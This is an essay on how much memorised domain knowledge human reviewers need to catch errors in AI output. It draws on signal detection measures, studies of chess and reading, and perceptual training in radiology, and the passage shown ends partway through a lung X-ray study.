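# How much memorized domain knowledge human reviewers need to catch AI errors

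## The checking task and the kinds of knowledge it can draw on

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Radiologists review AI readings of scans, programmers review AI-written code, and editors review AI-drafted text. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

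Reviewers used to know the facts of their field because they needed them every day. AI systems can now supply most of those facts on request, so a reviewer has less reason to carry them around. Take a pharmacist who no longer remembers the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and who receives an AI-written leaflet for adult patients. The leaflet is fluent, well organised and right in every detail but one: it gives the maximum as 5 g a day, where the usual limit is 4 g. Will the pharmacist notice? (Few working pharmacists would forget this particular number, but it can stand in for thousands that are easier to forget.)

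*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos against twelve human raters with teaching experience. The narration of one biology video placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, an early stage of cell division, but cells copy their DNA before division starts. The AI judge flagged the mistake, while all twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One rater commented that they lacked the domain knowledge to judge it.

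### Four steps of checking

Checking takes four steps. A reviewer has to suspect that something is wrong, investigate it, judge whether it is an error, and act on that judgement. The pharmacist has to pause at "5 g", look up the limit in a reference work, decide that it applies to the patients in question, and correct the leaflet even though the queue is long and the software has been right all week.

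A failure at any step lets the mistake through, but the steps depend on memory to different degrees. During investigation, reviewers can consult books and databases. Suspicion usually depends on what they already know, because hardly anyone looks up every sentence and reviewers have to choose which ones to check. Disagreements about how much a reviewer must remember are mostly about which step fails first.

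Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the oversight of whole AI systems as a similar loop: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. In their hospital example, a radiologist detects a wrong output from a diagnostic tool, decides that it endangers the patient, overrides it and changes the report. They say monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Domain knowledge can help with noticing and interpreting, but not when the interface hides the evidence. Intervening takes authority and willingness as well as skill. They treat gathering information as part of monitoring, but for the question of memory it is better to separate suspicion from investigation, because a reviewer who suspects nothing will not consult even an excellent reference work.

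### What a reviewer can know

"Knowledge" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without another. Recall is producing a fact from memory, such as a friend's phone number. Recognition is judging that something shown is familiar, normal or wrong, without having to produce the right answer. Many people who could not spell "rhythm" aloud will still see that "rythm" looks odd on the page. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) treats recognition as a signal that varies continuously in strength, so a person has to decide how strong it must be before saying yes. A reviewer likewise has to decide how strange a number must look before questioning it.

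Structural knowledge is knowing how the parts of a domain fit together, such as what causes what, which magnitudes are usual, and which things normally occur together. A home cook who has forgotten the recipe for bread still knows that it cannot call for as much salt as flour.

Perceptual learning is lasting improvement, through practice, in picking out the features that distinguish one thing from another. Parents of identical twins, for example, learn to tell them apart at a glance, often without being able to name the difference. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science locates the change in the perceptual system itself and traces the study of such real-life skills to work in 1897 on telegraph operators learning their code. Most of the evidence comes from vision research, and it is unclear whether skill at reading X-rays is a good model for skill at reviewing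 text. Researchers also treat a failure to carry over to new contexts as one sign that learning is perceptual, so a reviewer who has learned to spot junior colleagues' mistakes may not be able to spot a language model's.

Finally, reviewers can know how to check an answer, which means knowing where to find a trustworthy source and how to tell whether it applies. A traveller who has memorised no train times can still know to use the operator's timetable and, for a Sunday trip, to make sure it is the Sunday one.

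In the pharmacist's case, recall would expose the error at once. Recognition might make the pharmacist pause. Structural knowledge would probably help little, because 5 g is so close to 4 g. Knowing how to check would expose the error within a minute, but only if the pharmacist had paused to check.

### Kinds of error

Which ability matters depends on the mistake. The same leaflet could contain any of six kinds.

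| Error type | Example in the leaflet | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible value | A maximum of 40 g a day | Structural knowledge (40 g is eighty ordinary tablets) |
| Plausible but wrong value | A maximum of 5 g a day | Recall, recognition, or looking it up |
| Fabricated source | A citation of a guideline that does not exist | A search for the guideline |
| Internal inconsistency | Eight tablets a day in one paragraph, ten in another | Attentive reading |
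| Omission | No warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | Knowing what normally belongs in such a leaflet, or a checklist |
| Faulty inference | "It is sold without prescription, so a double dose is harmless" | Reasoning, with some structural knowledge |

The types of knowledge overlap. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used planted errors, which are known mistakes deliberately inserted to test whether reviewers find them. The reviewers were language models, but the errors would work equally well for testing people. One error changed a speed-up of 2.25× to 2.5× in one part of a manuscript while the results still gave 2.25×. A patient reader with no training in the field could catch that. Another attached "p = 0.08" to a claim that a method "significantly outperforms" the baseline. This is also a contradiction, but only a reader who knows that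 researchers conventionally reserve "significant" for p-values below 0.05 would recognise it.

### Measuring how well someone checks

A fair test of a reviewer measures both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Psychologists call the catch rate the hit rate. The catch rate alone is misleading because someone who flags everything scores 100%, so the test has to include correct outputs as well.

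Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertain evidence, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for the study of people who oversee AI, because it separates how well they can detect errors from how readily they report them. The theory assumes that every answer gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness. Wrong answers give a stronger feeling on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages:

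d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. A proportion of 50% lies in the middle, so its z is 0. The z for 84% is about +1, for 16% about −1, and for 98% about +2. A reviewer who flags right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0 and cannot tell them apart.

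Suppose a reviewer sees 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and flags 60 of the wrong and 10 of the right. The z of 0.60 is 0.25 and the z of 0.10 is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. After a manager complains about missed errors, the same reviewer flags 90 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones on the next test. The catch rate has risen by half, but the z of 0.90 is 1.28 and the z of 0.40 is −0.25, so d′ is still about 1.53. The reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

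That extra suspicion also leads to more false alarms, and how many depends on how common errors are. If 50 answers in every 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer catches 30 of them and raises 95 false alarms with the original habits, compared with 45 caught and 380 false alarms with the more suspicious habits. Catching the 15 additional errors therefore takes 285 more needless investigations.

A person with a higher catch rate can have lower sensitivity. WISE's online statistics tutorial *Signal Detection* compares one person who has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% with another who has rates of 75% and 24%. The second has a d′ of about 1.4, against 2.2 for the first. The percentage of correct decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Wixted gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test but have the same d′ of 2, because one is much readier to say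 yes.

Reports of d′ should still include the two rates behind it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1, well above that of the reviewer in the worked case, but few organisations could use an overseer that rejected more than half of all correct recommendations. The study also counts "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer names the requirement that the output actually violated. This count would be useful for human reviewers too, since a generally suspicious reviewer will flag some wrong answers by luck.

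A low catch rate can come from poor sensitivity or from a high threshold for flagging, and the two need different remedies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a growing reluctance to flag, and the remedies for reluctance would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. The paper also describes how radiologists in the 1940s worried that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and then learned that different thresholds were partly responsible. Radiologists responded by reading all the images with a low threshold and then re-examining the positive ones with a high threshold, which comes close to separating suspicion from judgement.

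Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both sets of feelings follow a bell curve with the same spread, and yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to check this. Small tests also give noisy estimates. Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 for a test of 100 wrong and 100 right cases under roughly similar conditions, so a measured 1.53 could easily reflect a true value of 1.3 or 1.8. They recommend planting errors where natural ones are too rare, but caution that the result holds only for the kinds of error planted.

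The proviso matters for reading the main experiment of Dong and colleagues. Their raters first scored the videos alone and then saw the AI judge's scores, among which the researchers had planted 26 wrong ones. The raters disagreed clearly with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct AI scores, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off on the five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off. The researchers had excluded every error that required knowledge from outside the video, so a lack of remembered facts cannot explain why the raters missed more than half of the planted errors. The experiment also shows little about the last step of checking. Raters seldom revised their own scores, even where they disagreed with the AI, but a rater who rejected a planted score was right to keep the score they had already given.

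### Forgotten, faded or never learned

Reviewers can lack knowledge for different reasons. Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid to remember or work out what one would otherwise do in one's head. A pharmacist who relies on a database for dose limits has offloaded those facts, but may keep everything else learned through practice, including a sense of when a dose looks high. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, as when a pharmacist who used to notice odd doses without effort no longer does after five years of approving software output. A recent graduate who has used the software since their first day at work may never have acquired the ability.

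Offloading, decay and never having acquired the skill could all produce the same score on a single test, so telling them apart takes different comparisons. The natural test for offloading is to compare the same reviewer with and without the reference work. Measuring decay requires testing the same people, unaided, at two points in time. People who never acquired the skill have no earlier level to compare with, so the evidence has to come from groups who learned in different ways. Gan and Gan make the related point that experiments on learning with AI provide evidence about how skills form, but do not estimate how fast an established checking skill deteriorates. A test that people take with the AI's help cannot settle either question. Gan and Gan also distinguish automation bias, in which a reviewer still has the skill but defers to the machine.

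The remedies also differ. A reviewer can look up an offloaded fact in about a minute, as long as something prompts the search. A faded skill needs renewed practice, and a skill that never formed has to be taught from the beginning.

There are four main views of what a reviewer needs. The first is that reviewers must have the facts in memory, because a wrong detail arouses suspicion only when it clashes with something they already know. The second is that they need recognition trained by long experience with real cases, which makes an error look wrong even to someone who could not state the correct answer. The third is that references and procedures can replace memory, because a reviewer who has to verify every important claim will check it whether or not it looks suspicious. The fourth is that attention and deference matter more than knowledge, because reviewers often miss or accept errors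 that they know enough to catch.

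## The case for keeping the facts in memory

The view that reviewers need facts in memory grew out of a debate about schools that long predates chatbots. Many American educators held that children no longer had to learn detailed information because they could always look it up. Hirsch (2000), in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?*, replied that looking things up takes knowledge too. Hirsch, who founded the Core Knowledge Foundation to promote fact-rich teaching, cited a study in which children looked up new words in a dictionary and then wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." He also imagined a beginner and a well-informed reader both looking up "planet". The well-informed reader learns a point or two about asteroids and comets, while the beginner has to take in "asteroids", "solar system" and "another star" all at once. People can absorb only three or four new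 items before they start to lose others.

These difficulties arise during investigation, after the reviewer has found a reason to consult a reference work. They matter most for people who review work outside their own field. A working pharmacist, for example, can read a dosing table. A chatbot can also explain a difficult entry in simpler words, but its answer isn't independent if the same system made the mistake.

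The larger difficulty comes one step earlier, at suspicion, where the argument for memory runs as follows:

1. Reviewers look up only the claims that seem doubtful.
2. A claim seems doubtful when it clashes with something the reviewer already knows.
3. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, is too small to take in a field's facts afresh for every check.
4. Reviewers must therefore already have the facts in long-term memory.

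### Doubt needs something to clash with

Reviewers look up only some claims mainly because they lack the time to look up all of them. In *Management as AI superpower* (2026), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania discusses a test of AI on professional tasks that took human experts seven hours on average. Checking an AI's attempt took an expert about an hour, and few people could look up every statement in that much work in an hour. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, leave even less time to look up claims. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that agents produce material faster than users can meaningfully review it, while users have to judge each decision as an expert in the task would.

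*The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how doubt arises. In its example, someone types 5 × 10 into a calculator and the display shows 500. A person who knows the multiplication tables expects 50 and feels at once that something is wrong. Psychologists call this mismatch a prediction error. A person who has always relied on calculators makes no prediction, so the 500 doesn't surprise them. Oakley and colleagues imagine a nurse in this position who mistypes a number and gives a patient ten times the intended dose. They support the general idea with neuroscience, such as the response of dopamine cells to unexpected outcomes, but they did not test whether people who know their tables catch more dosing errors.

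Omissions support the argument especially well, because a reviewer can't look up a statement that isn't there. In *On Working with Wizards* (2025), another post in his newsletter, Mollick describes asking an AI tool to make a video about developments in AI since he wrote his book. He checked all the facts and found the numbers correct. His main complaint was that the video didn't mention that he was only one of several co-authors of a study it discussed. A reviewer who didn't already know about the other co-authors could have checked every sentence in the video against a source and still missed the omission.

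Mollick made the general case in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), writing that "the path to expertise requires a grounding in facts". He argued that an architect can judge an AI's building plan because the architect knows design principles and building codes. He expected the need for people with such knowledge to grow as AI took over more work, but thought people would be tempted to skip the tedious learning it requires.

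Mitchell and her co-authors go further, arguing that using agents erodes the abilities that oversight depends on. They say that experienced people lose practice, a danger the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, and that newcomers may never learn the basics. They call robust domain knowledge a prerequisite for stepping in when automation fails. One of their examples is an experienced programmer who relies too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar language. This supports the case for memory, because such a programmer presumably still knows how software works in general but lacks the particulars of the language.

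Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to oversee, but Mitchell and colleagues attribute this difficulty as much to fatigue, trust and poorly designed interfaces as to missing knowledge. Their remedies range from regular unassisted work to enforced breaks. Their paper therefore supports domain knowledge as one requirement among several and does not show how much of it has to be memorised.

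### Chess, baseball and interrupted reading

The claim about working memory has a longer experimental record. Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, gives a demonstration in *How Knowledge Helps*, on the website Reading Rockets. Most people who read a list of 16 letters once can repeat about seven. If the same letters are grouped as CNN, FBI, CBS, CIA and NCAA, the task is much easier for anyone who knows the abbreviations. Each familiar group, which psychologists call a chunk, takes up about as much room in working memory as a single letter, so stored knowledge lets a person think about more at once.

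In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied chunks, the groups of pieces that players take in together. They tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner, who each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about two dozen pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood in random places, the master did no better than the beginner. The players also copied positions that stayed in view, and their glances back at the board helped the researchers identify the chunks. Later experiments with more players found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, but confirmed that their advantage is much larger on real positions.

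*Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988) reports the best-known experiment with text. Recht and Leslie divided 64 junior high school students into four groups of 16 by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each student read an account of half an inning, acted it out with figures, retold it, summarised it and sorted its sentences by importance. Students who knew baseball did better on every measure, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on reading ability. According to Willingham, poor readers who knew the game understood the passage better than good readers who did not. He explains that a student who knows baseball can store a series of throws as one "double play", while the others have to remember each throw.

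Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch offered an account of how experts get around the limits of working memory in *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995). They proposed that people with enough practice in a field can file new information in long-term memory within seconds and keep only a few cues to it in mind. One of their cases was a student who could repeat about seven digits when he began training and about 80 after some two years. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. His memory for letters stayed ordinary. Ericsson and Kintsch also drew on experiments that interrupted people in the middle of a text with an unrelated task. The readers needed only a fraction of a second longer for the next sentence, and they understood the text as well as readers whom nobody had interrupted. (Oakley and colleagues use the term "long-term working memory" for a different idea, a proposed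 way in which brain cells keep information available for minutes or hours.)

These results show that working memory is less limited than is assumed in the argument for memorised facts. An expert reading a long AI-written report can keep far more than seven things readily available. But this ability depends on what the expert already knows, so people who have memorised more still have an advantage.

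How much the limit matters also depends on the error. A reviewer checking the pharmacist's leaflet against a reference work only has to remember one number for a few seconds. But a treatment plan that combines six drugs has fifteen pairs that could interact, and a reviewer who has to look up every drug may lose track of the plan before finding the pair that matters.

### What the experiments leave out

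None of these experiments asked anyone to find a mistake. Remembering a chessboard or understanding a ball game may help with that, but the connection needs separate evidence. More recent research on reading has the same gap. *Rediscovering Knowledge as the Key to Reading* (Willingham and Hirsch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between high school students' reading scores and their general knowledge, even after allowing for IQ. It also describes a study of children who entered lotteries for places at schools with a knowledge-rich curriculum, in which attending such a school raised reading scores by about 16 percentile points. These are strong results about comprehension, though Willingham and Hirsch call knowledge necessary but not sufficient for reading well.

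Good comprehension might even hide errors. Willingham and Hirsch describe a text in which a rope is wearing out from the sun and rain, and someone says, "We shall have to get a new one." Readers know at once that "one" means the rope, not the sun, because their knowledge settles the ambiguity before they notice it. In the same way, readers could correct a mistake without noticing it. If a leaflet allowed eight tablets "in 24 minutes", many pharmacists would probably read "minutes" as "hours".

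The 1982 experiment *Learning New Information from Text* casts more direct doubt on the idea that readers become suspicious when a text contradicts what they know. Average and poor readers read passages on matters about which they had correct beliefs, wrong beliefs or none. They learned completely new information more easily than they corrected wrong beliefs. When the text contradicted what they believed, they tended to answer later questions from their prior beliefs instead of from the text, but this does not mean they had noticed the contradiction. Similarly, a pharmacist reviewing a leaflet could read "5 g", later tell a patient the correct "4 g", and still have let the leaflet go out with the error. In a related failure, which psychologists call knowledge neglect, people fail to use a fact they know when a text contradicts it.

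The results also imply that outdated knowledge can cause false alarms. A reviewer who remembers an old dose limit will notice a conflict when the AI correctly gives the current one, and may wrongly change the leaflet to the old figure.

Willingham describes a reaction closer to suspicion, in which readers stop and think because they cannot connect a sentence with what came before, such as a remark about carrying fish in a purse to a formal party. Readers also stop when they know too little about the subject. In an eye-tracking study he cites, readers slowed down and looked back more often in a text about unfamiliar diseases than in one about common diseases such as flu. A newcomer to a field will therefore pause at many correct statements, while an expert pauses less often, so each of the expert's pauses may be a better sign that something is wrong. In signal detection terms, knowledge could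 raise d′ by reducing false alarms as well as by increasing the catch rate, though the eye-tracking study measured neither.

Mollick's own experience shows that people who know a great deal can still miss an error. He gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model released in 2025, the first major paper of his academic career. The paper had taken him more than a year to write, and expert readers and peer reviewers had reviewed it carefully. In under ten minutes, the model found a small error involving numbers in two linked tables. Mollick confirmed the error and wrote that nobody had found it before. He knew the paper well, but nothing had made him compare those two sets of numbers.

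### Separate facts or organised patterns

The chess results suggest that expert knowledge is more than a list of facts. The master's advantage came from familiarity with arrangements that occur in real games. It almost disappeared when the board was random, even though the master still knew the pieces and the rules. Some psychologists therefore treat chess skill as a kind of trained perception. Baseball knowledge seems to have worked in a similar way. The students needed to know how plays usually unfold, and a list of players' batting averages would have helped them little.

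But the patterns are numerous and specific. A common estimate is that a chess master has stored about 50,000 of them, and masters remember a position less well when it is shown in mirror image. If they relied only on general principles, reversing the board should hardly matter. Organised knowledge in chess thus depends on a very large store of particulars, which is much of what Hirsch and Willingham say about knowledge in general. The difference is that a master would recognise many of these particulars on the board but could not list them from memory.

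Relying too heavily on the baseball experiment would be unwise. *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on the website of the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg, notes that the study was small and that many people know it only second-hand. It had 16 students in each group and used one passage about one sport, so it cannot show which parts of baseball knowledge improved comprehension. Shanahan on Literacy, a blog about reading instruction, describes the study as well done and concludes that knowledge contributed more to comprehension than reading ability did. Neither source separates knowing facts about baseball from knowing how a game fits together.

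### How exact the stored knowledge must be

Even if reviewers need stored knowledge to doubt an answer, they may not need the full fact. In the calculator example, anyone who knows that five tens are less than a hundred will reject 500, even if they don't know the answer is 50. Similarly, if a leaflet recommends taking a cholesterol drug with grapefruit juice, a pharmacist who remembers only that the juice interferes with some of these drugs knows enough to check a reference work to find out whether this one is affected.

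With numbers, the necessary precision depends on the size of the error. Suppose a reviewer remembers many dose limits, but only roughly, and becomes suspicious when a stated limit is too far above the remembered one. If errors of memory follow a bell curve on a scale of ratios, sensitivity to an overstated limit is

d′ = ln(stated limit ÷ true limit) ÷ ln(typical error of memory)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the typical error is a factor, such as 2 for someone whose memory is usually off by up to double or half. For a limit of 40 g instead of 4 g, this reviewer has a d′ of ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 3.3. For 5 g instead of 4 g, d′ is only about 0.3. If the reviewer accepts false alarms on 10% of correct limits, the catch rate is about 98% for tenfold errors and 17% for errors like the one in the leaflet.

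Now suppose a better-informed colleague usually remembers figures to within a factor of 1.25. At the same false-alarm rate, the colleague catches practically all the tenfold errors, as the first reviewer nearly did, but still only 39% of the smaller ones. Real memories will not follow the formula exactly, but it shows that reviewers can catch gross errors with a rough sense of scale, while catching small ones reliably requires either nearly exact memory or a habit of looking up numbers that seem fine.

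Mollick's more recent writing fits the idea that coarse knowledge can often be enough to raise doubt. His executive MBA students, many of whom worked as doctors or managers, built start-ups with AI in four days. He says they succeeded partly because they could tell when a financial model or medical report was "off", an ability he attributes to frameworks they had learned in classes and jobs. This is a teacher's impression of one class, and he gives no count of the errors the students missed.

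### Structure learned through facts

Defenders of memorisation can accept that reviewers rely largely on structural knowledge to catch errors, but argue that people build this knowledge from facts. Oakley and colleagues say that schemata, mental frameworks much like structural knowledge, develop through repeated experience and recall. A child who has memorised that 4 × 3 = 12 can later sense that 12/3 is 4, while one who has always used a calculator lacks that intuition. Hirsch likewise insists that facts are "rarely inert or isolated". He cites a computer model of vocabulary learning by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, in which each encounter with a word also refines the meanings of related words. On this account, a pharmacist's sense that a dose looks high comes from having learned hundreds of particular doses.

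Supporters of this reply need not favour drilling lists. A summary of Willingham's *Knowledge and Practice* says that facts should be meaningful and that people can pick them up incidentally. Mollick is stricter and counts rote memorisation among the requirements for mastering any field. Willingham and Hirsch describe a programme that taught first-grade pupils specific science content along with broader ideas, such as how scientists study events in the distant past, and continued into second grade. The pupils later did better than others at reading about science, particularly when the texts used concepts or words related to what they had learned. This suggests that the benefits are greatest close to the material a person has studied, but it cannot show what the facts or the broad ideas would have achieved alone, because the pupils learned them together.

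The reply is persuasive about how people acquire structure, but its implications for people who already have it are less clear. Showing that they learned the facts first does not establish whether they still need to remember them. A pharmacist's sense of scale may outlast the exact figures that built it, in which case a reference work can supply the figures, or it may fade along with them, in which case the pharmacist needs to rehearse the facts regularly.

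This uncertainty leads to very different standards for reviewers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes asking whether the person overseeing an AI system could still do the job without it, which would require keeping most working knowledge fresh. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert who judges work that they may be unable to produce themselves, but they worry that AI is removing the entry-level jobs in which people used to develop such judgement. Both positions give newcomers a reason to learn the facts of a field. The case for making experienced reviewers rehearse those facts is weaker, except where a small error would do serious harm and nobody would think to check for it.

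## The case for trained recognition over recalled facts

If reviewers notice errors the way chess masters recognise familiar positions, years of handling real cases will help them more than memorised facts. This view depends on a claim about perception that American psychologists debated in 1955.

### Enrichment or differentiation

In *Perceptual learning* (1955), James and Eleanor Gibson argued that the senses provide a rich signal from the start, and that people get better at perceiving something by learning to pick out more of what is there. They called this differentiation, in contrast to enrichment, the view that everyone gets the same meagre signal and experienced people add stored associations to it. In their experiment, people looked at a spiral scribble and then went through a pack of cards showing either the same scribble or variants with more coils, a tighter spiral or a reversed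 direction. At first people accepted many of the variants as the original. Adults needed only about three passes through the pack to sort the cards correctly, although nobody told them which answers were right.

The memory psychologist Leo Postman replied later that year in defence of associations. He objected that "differentiation" described the improvement without explaining it. In his view, people had learned to attach a different response to each drawing.

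The dispute matters to reviewers because the two accounts imply different training. If Postman was right, a wrong dose looks odd to reviewers because it differs from the one they remember, so they need to know the facts. If the Gibsons were right, people can learn to see a fault without memorizing the correct answer. The pharmacist's leaflet fits Postman's account better. Anyone can see the difference between "4 g" and "5 g", but looking at the 5 won't show that it should be a 4. A hairline fracture on an X-ray, however, is a faint mark among many similar ones, and an untrained person may not see it.

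The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* distinguishes changes in perception from changes in belief. It cites William James's example of a drinker who can taste whether a glass of a certain wine came from the upper or lower half of the bottle. Learning can also redirect attention, as when expert footballers watch an attacker's hips for longer than less skilled defenders do. A reviewer who reads that AI systems invent citations has gained a belief, but if the reviewer's eyes go to the citations first after a few hundred documents, that is closer to perceptual learning.

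### Discovery and fluency

Philip Kellman of the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed his account partly with Patrick Garrigan, sorts the effects of such practice into two groups. Discovery effects are changes in which information people pick up, and fluency effects are changes in how easily they pick it up. Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, describe how the two feed each other:

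1. Newcomers attend to relevant and irrelevant features alike, usually one at a time.
2. With practice they select the relevant features and ignore the rest.
3. They begin to take in several features as one unit, and then to notice relations between units.
4. All this becomes faster and takes less attention.
5. The spare attention lets them discover subtler relations, and the cycle starts again.

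Early research on telegraph operators fits this pattern. Operators learning to receive Morse code reached plateaus where further practice seemed not to help, and then improved again. William Bryan and Noble Harter concluded in 1899 that during the plateaus the operators had been making their existing skill automatic, which freed them to hear larger patterns. Similarly, a new code reviewer might read a loop line by line, while an experienced colleague takes it in as one unit and has enough attention left to notice that it runs one time too many.

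Much of the modern evidence comes from medical images. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides a radiologist's work into detecting a finding, recognising it as abnormal, identifying its type and reaching a diagnosis. Waite and colleagues point out that factual knowledge does not help with an abnormality the radiologist never detected. In two studies they cite, 60–80% of interpretation errors were missed findings. That range probably overstates how often radiologists fail to see an abnormality, because it includes abnormalities they looked at long enough to take in but dismissed as harmless. Only eye tracking can separate these cases, and hospitals do not routinely use it.

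The skill is also narrow. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in the crowded pictures of the children's books.

### Broken hips

The most striking evidence for trained recognition comes from Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*. They recruited 142 people who knew nothing about reading X-rays, most of them undergraduates. Each person saw one hip at a time and pressed a key to say whether it was broken. After a wrong answer, the computer displayed the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture. Nobody taught the participants any rules or anatomy.

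The researchers ran six experiments with 200 to 1,280 training trials, followed by a test on new images without feedback. In the two experiments that began with a test, the students scored 55.9% before training, when guessing would have given 50%. For comparison, five certified radiologists with an average of 8.5 years' experience and five resident doctors in their first or second year of radiology training judged images from the same pool.

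Chen and colleagues estimated that the five best students in a group would match the residents after 1,037 images and the certified radiologists after 1,121. At the students' average pace of 2.77 seconds per image, that would take 48 and 52 minutes. The researchers got these estimates by drawing a straight line between the results of groups that had trained on 640 images and a group that had trained on 1,280 over two days. The average student did not reach even the residents' level after 1,280 images.

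Some of the top five students in a group will owe their place to lucky guesses, so the researchers ranked students on the first half of the final test and scored them only on the second half. In the groups behind the estimate, each half had 40 images, so the top five's score was based on only 200 answers and could easily be off by two percentage points.

The comparison also has a selection problem that is harder to remove. It sets roughly the most perceptive fifth of the students against radiologists who were not selected for perceptual ability. Chen and colleagues focused on the best students because hospitals also select radiologists on merit, but Waite and colleagues note that radiology programmes choose applicants by academic records, letters and a short interview, none of which directly measures perceptual ability. Five radiologists are also too few to establish how well the profession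 would do, and these five had no practice with the cropped pictures.

Half of the test images showed a fracture, whereas errors in AI output are often much rarer, so a larger share of a reviewer's flags could be false alarms. If a trainee caught 90% of fractures and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy hips, nine out of ten flags would be correct on the test, but only about one in three would be correct if one hip in twenty were broken.

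Even so, the experiment shows that some people can learn to detect one kind of fault very well without learning any facts about it. But Chen and colleagues expected only part of this skill to carry over to other bones, and they still thought an accurate diagnosis required an understanding of disease.

Chen and colleagues tried to speed up the training by having one group practise only on 62 images that earlier students had found difficult, showing each image four times. This group did worse on the final test than students who had seen fewer images from the ordinary mix. Repetition did no harm in itself, since students who saw 320 images twice did as well as students who saw 640 different ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difficult images were a poor sample of what the test contained. A course for reviewers using only an AI system's hardest-to-spot mistakes might fail for the same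 reason.

### Half a second with a tissue sample

In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) tested whether a short course could also produce the rapid first impression that experienced doctors report. Twenty undergraduates learned to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four types of disease. A computer program gave feedback after each answer and dropped a category once the student had identified it correctly and quickly three times in a row. Training took about 45 minutes on average.

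The students then saw 288 images for half a second each, half of them normal, and said whether each was abnormal. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.06. A person with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would catch about 70% of the abnormal images and wrongly flag about 30% of the normal ones. The students did about as well on images they had never seen (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10), so they were not simply remembering pictures. However, they did not take this test before the training, so they may already have had some of this ability.

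The students were much worse at naming what was wrong. When they correctly called an image abnormal, they picked the right disease 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could also detect abnormalities without being aware of it. On the 45% of trials where they said they were guessing, their d′ was still 0.68. A reviewer may likewise have a faint sense that a paragraph is wrong but dismiss it because they can't explain it.

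DiGirolamo and colleagues then asked which part of the training predicted success. Students who had needed fewer examples to learn what normal tissue looked like were better at detecting abnormalities, which accounted for 44% of the differences between students. The number of examples they had needed to learn the diseases did not predict their performance. The link appeared only in answers that students said they knew, not in those they called guesses. The researchers think this supports an older theory that radiologists compare each image with a mental template of a normal one. A correlation among 20 students is weak evidence, and it does not show that extra normal examples would help, since the most successful students had seen the fewest. But if the theory also applies to people who review AI output, learning what correct output looks like would prepare them for errors that nobody has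 catalogued yet.

### Tumours, and the wrong lesson

Broken hips may be unusually easy to spot, because students scored a little above chance before any training. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) used a harder task. Its 60 untrained participants could not at first tell chest X-rays with tumours from normal ones at all. Over four days, they saw 720 pairs of X-rays. For each pair, they chose the X-ray they thought had a tumour, clicked where they thought the tumour was, and received feedback on both answers.

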